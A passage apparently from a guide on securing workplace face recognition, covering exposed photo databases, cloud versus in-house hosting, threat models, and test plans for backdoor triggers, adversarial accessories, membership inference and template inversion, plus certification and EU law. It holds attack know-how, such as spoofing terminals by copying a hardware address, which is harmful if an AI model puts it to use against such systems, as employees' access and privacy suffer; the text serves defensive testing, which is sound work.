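In August 2026, Biometric Update's *ClarityCheck’s exposed biometric databases present major identity theft, fraud risk* reported that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler had found 9,042,977 image files in an open database. The files belonged to ClarityCheck, a service that identifies people from an uploaded photo. PetaPixel's *Nine Million Photos of People's Faces Discovered in Exposed Database* (2026) attributed the exposure to an unsecured storage area on Amazon's cloud.

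Bada (2026) notes in *9 millions de photos exposées* that the photo storage had no password and that its web address was in the code of ClarityCheck's own website. ClarityCheck disputes that the photos were publicly exposed, arguing that a visitor had to know the address, which no search engine listed. An operator who relies on an internal address staying secret makes the same mistake. Fowler doesn't claim that anyone misused the photos.

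ClarityCheck promised in its policy to delete uploaded photos after 14 days. If all the files were uploads no more than 14 days old, the service must have received almost 650,000 a day. More likely, it kept many photos longer than promised or got some from elsewhere. The files were pictures, so a thief wouldn't have needed template inversion to get faces from them.

About two weeks later, *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reported a larger leak that was, according to its headline, "allegedly traced to" IDScan.net, a company that scans identity documents. If the allegation is right, the leak shows that a company can guard its own gallery well and still lose its employees' portraits through a contractor that checked their driving licences.

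Neither case involved a gallery of templates on a private server, so these cases don't show how often such galleries leak. Published cases probably understate how often that happens, because researchers like Fowler can find open cloud storage but can't look inside a company's private network.

### Is a cloud provider safer?

A cloud provider can fix a flaw once, on its own servers, and protect all its customers the same day. With an in-house system, Anna's employer has to learn about the flaw, wait for the vendor's update and install it at every door. The ZKTeco terminal that Trend Micro tested ran a 2015 version of Android with security patches from April 2016. Ciancaglini and colleagues warn that customers who use such terminals take back duties a provider would normally perform, including monitoring and physical security. They add that tampering may take longer to notice when the device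 makes all the decisions.

A provider also sees more attacks than a single company does. If someone tries the same forged request once at each of 100 companies, each company sees one odd entry in its logs, while a provider that serves all of them sees 100. The provider can also afford specialists to investigate them.

However, a provider holds many galleries in one place. Suppose 1,000 companies share a provider that has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, whereas a company that hosts its own gallery has a 3% chance (made-up figures again). For Anna, the provider is three times as safe. Across all the companies, an average of 10 galleries a year are breached instead of 30, but a breach at the provider exposes all 1,000 at once. Such a large target attracts better attackers, which may push the 1% up. The provider's public interface also allows the query attacks that a closed server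 prevents.

Buying a cloud service doesn't transfer all of the security work either. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* explains that providers use a "shared responsibility model", in which the provider supplies the security features but the customer has to switch them on, which many customers don't know.

For a company with no security staff, a good provider is probably the safer place for a gallery, especially if the company encrypts the templates and keeps the key. In-house hosting is better for an operator that trained its own extractor and has people to patch, monitor and test the system. An operator that installs a vendor's terminal and then neglects it gets the disadvantages of both options.

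### Making the system internal in fact

Separating duties makes insider fraud harder because Dave would need an accomplice. The clerk who photographs a new employee shouldn't be able to activate the record, and the administrator who runs the server shouldn't hold the key that decrypts the gallery. This separation requires a personal account for each administrator. On the Telpo terminal, anyone who knew the shared password could administer the device, so nobody could have identified from a log who added a user.

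Encrypted templates and weights protect against stolen disks and careless backups, but not against someone who controls the machine while it runs.

Signing model files protects against an attacker who alters the weights to hide one person. Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures for model files. A signature is safer, because an administrator who replaces the file can also replace a checksum stored next to it, but can't produce a new signature without the private key. The company has to keep that key on another machine, and the server or terminal has to check the signature every time it loads the model. Developers often compress a network before they install it on a small device, and Smith and Ingram describe research in which the compression itself activates hidden behaviour. Because a valid signature proves only that the signer approved the file, the signer should test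 the compressed version that will actually run before signing it.

Logs are most useful when the company compares them with other records. The Megvii tablet photographed everyone who stood in front of it, but an attacker could open the door over the network without standing there. Comparing the door openings with the face matches would reveal any opening without a match. Comparing the gallery with the payroll at the end of the month would reveal the fictitious cleaner. The logs have to go to a machine where the administrators of the face recognition system can't edit them.

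Network isolation would have prevented many of the terminal attacks. CISA recommends that operators keep such devices off the internet, put them behind firewalls and separate them from the business network. Trend Micro also advises keeping a list of approved device addresses. That list gives little protection on its own, because the Megvii server accepted commands from anyone who copied the tablet's hardware address, which was sometimes on a label on the back of the tablet. Encrypted connections that authenticate both sides are much more secure, if the product supports them. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that AI models can complete simulated network intrusions, so machines on a private network still need their own security.

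The company should also delete what it no longer uses, including old extractors, saved models that still have the classification layer, backups, and data on discarded terminals. The Telpo terminal kept photos of registered users in an ordinary folder that anyone could open through the USB port, and each file had the person's name on it.

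## How can an operator test whether its in-house system resists these attacks?

Suppose Anna moves to a larger company that has enrolled 20,000 employees. The company bought an extractor from a vendor, fine-tuned it on photos of 3,000 employees and runs it on its own server. Nobody watches the doors. Employees show only their faces, so the matcher compares each face with all 20,000 templates.

The company has to set the threshold first, because most of the results depend on it. At a FAR of 1 in 10,000, NIST's example for a phone, a stranger would match at least one of the 20,000 templates about 86% of the time. At 1 in 20 million, that chance falls to 0.1%. The company can check for this lower rate using the 17,000 employees it left out of fine-tuning. They form about 144 million pairs, of which about seven should match if the threshold is right. This estimate is rough because each person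 appears in thousands of pairs. Including the other 3,000 employees would make the FAR look too low, since fine-tuning pushed their embeddings apart.

With such a strict threshold, the system also refuses Anna more often. If the FRR is too high, the company can ask employees to present a card first. Each attempt then needs only one comparison, so a FAR of 1 in 10,000 is strict enough.

### Who might attack, and with what

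A threat model lists the attackers a system should withstand, what they have and what they want:

| Attacker | What they have | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, a stranger | The vendor's original extractor, staff photos from the web, five attempts before an alarm | To match any of the 20,000 |
| Dave, an employee | His own enrolment | To let others in under his name |
| Someone who tampered with the vendor's model | Control over the weights before the sale | A hidden trigger that opens doors |
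| A thief or a dishonest administrator | Copies of the weights and the gallery | The names of the 3,000, and faces that work elsewhere |

Ben's tools include the vendor's extractor because a copy could leak from any of the vendor's other customers. The company should also write down which attacks its threat model leaves out. This one doesn't cover Ben walking in behind an employee who holds the door open, which is easier than any attack in the table.

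### One test for each attack

"The door's threshold" below means the one the company actually uses:

| Attack | Test | Measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Put known and newly calculated patterns on photos of different people | Share of different-person pairs that match at the door's threshold | Above 0.1% for any pattern |
| Enrolment in a mask | Send employees to enrol in disguise | Disguised people enrolled | Any |
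| Adversarial face | Send people who aren't enrolled to a real door in calculated accessories | Share who get in at the door's threshold | Any without the weights, above 10% with them |
| Query attack | Look for scores and try to exceed the limit on attempts | Scores shown, attempts before an alarm | Any score, or a sixth attempt |
| Membership inference | Compare the 3,000 with other staff | Share of the 3,000 flagged at a cut-off that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others | Above 1% |
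| Attribute inference | Train a neural network on copied templates | Balanced accuracy for sex and ethnicity | More than 5 points above guessing |
| Template inversion | Turn copied templates into portraits | Share that match another photo of the person at the door's threshold | Above 1% |

The pass marks are judgement calls, and a company that guards dangerous chemicals should choose stricter ones. Whatever marks it chooses, it should set them before it has the results.

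Judging by the published attacks, unprotected templates would almost certainly fail the last two tests, so it is more useful to give the testers a copy of the gallery in the state a thief would find it, such as an encrypted backup.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor, so the company has to search for the trigger. The search resembles the calculation of an adversarial example, except that it looks for one pattern that makes many different people match each other:

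$$\max_{\mathbf{t}}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(i,j)}\cos\big(f(\mathbf{x}_i\oplus\mathbf{t}),\,f(\mathbf{x}_j\oplus\mathbf{t})\big)$$

**x**<sub>i</sub> and **x**<sub>j</sub> are photos of two different people, ⊕ **t** means pasting the pattern **t** onto a photo, and *M* is the number of pairs. The testers limit the size of the pattern and repeat the search with smaller and smaller limits.

Even a clean extractor has such patterns, as the FIBA mask showed, but they usually have to cover a lot of the face. If a patch the size of a stamp is enough, while other extractors of the same design need one five times as large, the company has good reason to suspect a backdoor. It can't prove that somebody planted the pattern, but a small sticker that lets strangers in is a security problem either way.

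A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. A patch of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can take about 10<sup>30</sup> forms, and testing a million per second would take about 40 million billion years. Following the gradient avoids most of that work, but the search can get stuck, and it covers only the kind of pattern the testers chose, so a search for small patches won't find stripes across the whole face. The search also covers only the extractor, so the detector and the antispoofer need separate searches.

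The company can measure how well its searchers find backdoors. It plants backdoors in, for example, 20 copies of the extractor, mixes them with clean copies and asks the searchers to identify the bad ones. If they find 18, they would probably catch most triggers of that kind. The result doesn't apply to other kinds of trigger, so a scan that finds nothing can't replace knowing where the weights and photos came from.

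### Who was among the 3,000?

Small training sets leak more than large ones, so the company will probably fail the membership test. The harm depends on how it chose the 3,000 people. If they were volunteers, a leak would reveal little, but if they all worked at a secret site, it would identify them as workers there.

The comparison group must differ from the 3,000 only in not having been used for training. The best way to ensure this is to draw the 3,000 at random before fine-tuning and photograph everyone with the same cameras. If the company has already fine-tuned on head-office staff, it should photograph people from both groups again, in the same place and the same week. Differences in pose and image quality would distort the result most. Öztürk and Marcel found a weaker and less consistent effect for age. Ethnicity made little difference to three of their four statistics but more to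 the fourth, which compares each person with everyone else in the test. That statistic also depends on how many others there are, so the testers should score both groups against the same set of people.

The company can run the whole test on the vendor's original extractor, which was not trained on the staff photos. An outside auditor often can't do this because it has no copy of the original model. If the test still seems to identify the 3,000, the two groups differ for some other reason and the comparison is unfair.

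Öztürk and Marcel report the AUC because they wanted to compare models across all possible cut-offs. For the company, the AUC can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 5% of the 3,000 with certainty and can't distinguish the rest from non-members. Its AUC is

$$0.05\times 1+0.95\times 0.5=0.525$$

which looks harmless. But at a cut-off that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, the attack flags about 153 of the 3,000 and only 17 of the other 17,000. Anyone it flags has a 90% chance of having been in the training data.

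Measuring a rate as low as 0.1% takes many non-members. With only 500, 0.1% is half a person, so the company would have to report the result at 1% instead.

### With and without the weights

The company should test the system against adversarial faces twice, at the same threshold. One team gets the weights of the fine-tuned extractor and the antispoofer. The other gets only what Ben could obtain, which includes the vendor's original extractor. Withholding that extractor would make the system look safer than it is, because a fine-tuned model may still respond much like the one it came from. If the company has only one team, it should run the test without the weights first, so that what the testers learn from the weights doesn't affect that test.

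Both teams make wearable accessories and try them at a real door, in different light and with the antispoofer running. An attempt succeeds if the door opens, no matter whose template the face matched. If 40 of 100 testers get in for the team that has the weights and none of 100 for the team that doesn't, the difference of 40 percentage points measures how much of the protection depends on keeping the weights secret. That protection would be lost if somebody copied the model file. If the rates were 3% and 0%, the system would hold up well even after a theft. If they were 40% and 35%, guarding the weights would achieve little against this attack.

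A physical test of this size is too expensive to repeat after every update. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, offer a cheaper check called RobFace, a fixed set of adversarial faces designed to transfer between models. An operator can run its system on them like any other software test, without needing the model's weights or a new search for adversarial faces. A sudden rise in errors after an update would be a useful warning. A good result is weaker evidence of resistance, because a real attacker can prepare new faces for that system.

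### How many attempts a claim needs

If none of 100 testers gets in, the true success rate could still be about 3%. With a true rate *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For *n* = 100, this gives 2.95%. Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

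| Claim at 95% confidence | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 3% | 99 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single success changes the calculation. One success in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but repeated tries with the same glasses aren't independent. If ten testers each try one pair ten times, the company may have only ten independent attempts, and zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The company should therefore spend its budget on more people and designs before repetitions.

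However many attempts the testers make, their result covers only the attacks they tried. "Below 3%" applies to these testers using these methods, and a more skilled team might succeed more often.

### Advai's assessment

*Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*, a case study published by the UK government, describes how Advai, a company that tests AI systems, attacked a face verification system used for authentication. Advai tested whether the system could detect attempts to get past the face match or the liveness check, and whether it resisted fake images and manipulation of the features the model relies on.

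Advai found that beards, glasses and "sex-based features" biased the model, and recommended more varied training data. It also produced a comparative rating to help non-technical buyers choose a supplier.

Advai's case study leaves out almost everything an operator would need to judge how well the system did. It doesn't name the system or give the threshold, the number of attempts, the success rates or the date. It lists "measurable resistance to sophisticated attacks" as a benefit but gives no measurements. Advai may have to keep these details confidential for its client. The government hosts the case study, but Advai wrote it about its own work.

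*Adversarial Attacks for Facial Verification Systems*, a web page by someone who worked on an Advai project, may describe the same assessment. The team prepared altered photos on open-source surrogate models and submitted them to commercial systems through the ordinary user interfaces. The strongest attacks made a system mistake one person for another whom the team had chosen. The page gives no success rate either, because a confidentiality agreement covers the details.

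The account is evidence that transferred attacks work against commercial products, but only for uploaded pictures. Anna's company can avoid the same vagueness by requiring its testers to report the threshold, the number of people and designs, and every failed attempt.

### What certificates cover

A vendor may answer questions about attacks with a certificate. The three best-known schemes each cover part of the problem:

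| Scheme | What it tests | What it leaves to Anna's company |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Photos, screens and masks in front of the camera | Patterns calculated against its own extractor |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Forged images or video fed in behind the camera | Presentation attacks and the quality of the encryption |
| NIST's face recognition evaluations | Error rates of the algorithms that vendors submit | The fine-tuned extractor, and deliberate attacks on it |

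ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test an antispoofer and report its errors. But a laboratory can test only the fakes it has, and it has no reason to make glasses with a pattern calculated for one company's fine-tuned extractor.

CEN/TS 18099 is still provisional. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) initially limits its validity to three years, after which it may become a full European standard. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attack testing and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. A sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), explains how the laboratory iBeta applies the specification. iBeta rates each attack by factors such as the time and expertise required, and tests up to a chosen level of difficulty. Virtual cameras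 belong to the second level and changes to a phone's operating system to the third. An international version of the specification should follow in 2027.

These examples mostly concern phones and computers that the attacker owns. At Anna's company, an injection attack is more likely to come from a device on the network that poses as a door camera, as in the Megvii case. The company therefore has to test the door cameras' network connection itself, even if the vendor's phone app has a certificate.

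A vendor's NIST result applies to the extractor before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 3,000 people may make the extractor worse at recognising everyone else, so the company has to measure the extractor's error rates again.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It names data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

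The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already in service on the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus left the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, unchanged.

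Article 15 probably won't bind Anna's company even in December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place face recognition that controls access to secure areas in company offices outside the high-risk category. They give a similar example in which the system compares one face with a whole database of permitted people. The draft isn't quite consistent, because it discusses that example under verification, which it defines as a one-to-one check. But identification counts as "remote" only if people take no active part, and employees who step up to a door camera do take part.

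The exemption depends on how the company uses the system. If the company ran the same extractor on corridor footage to identify a suspected thief, the system would probably become high-risk, since the draft guidelines give a burglary suspect filmed on private property as an example. The guidelines are not final, and the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission intends to adopt them by the end of 2026. Data protection law applies however the system is classified.

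Companies outside Article 15 can still use the standards written to support such rules. The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), deals with the cybersecurity of high-risk AI and went out for comment in May 2026. Its abstract, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, lists poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. According to the summary in arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a separate standard for AI models and systems in general also covers membership inference and model inversion, and says operators should delete data securely when they retire a model.
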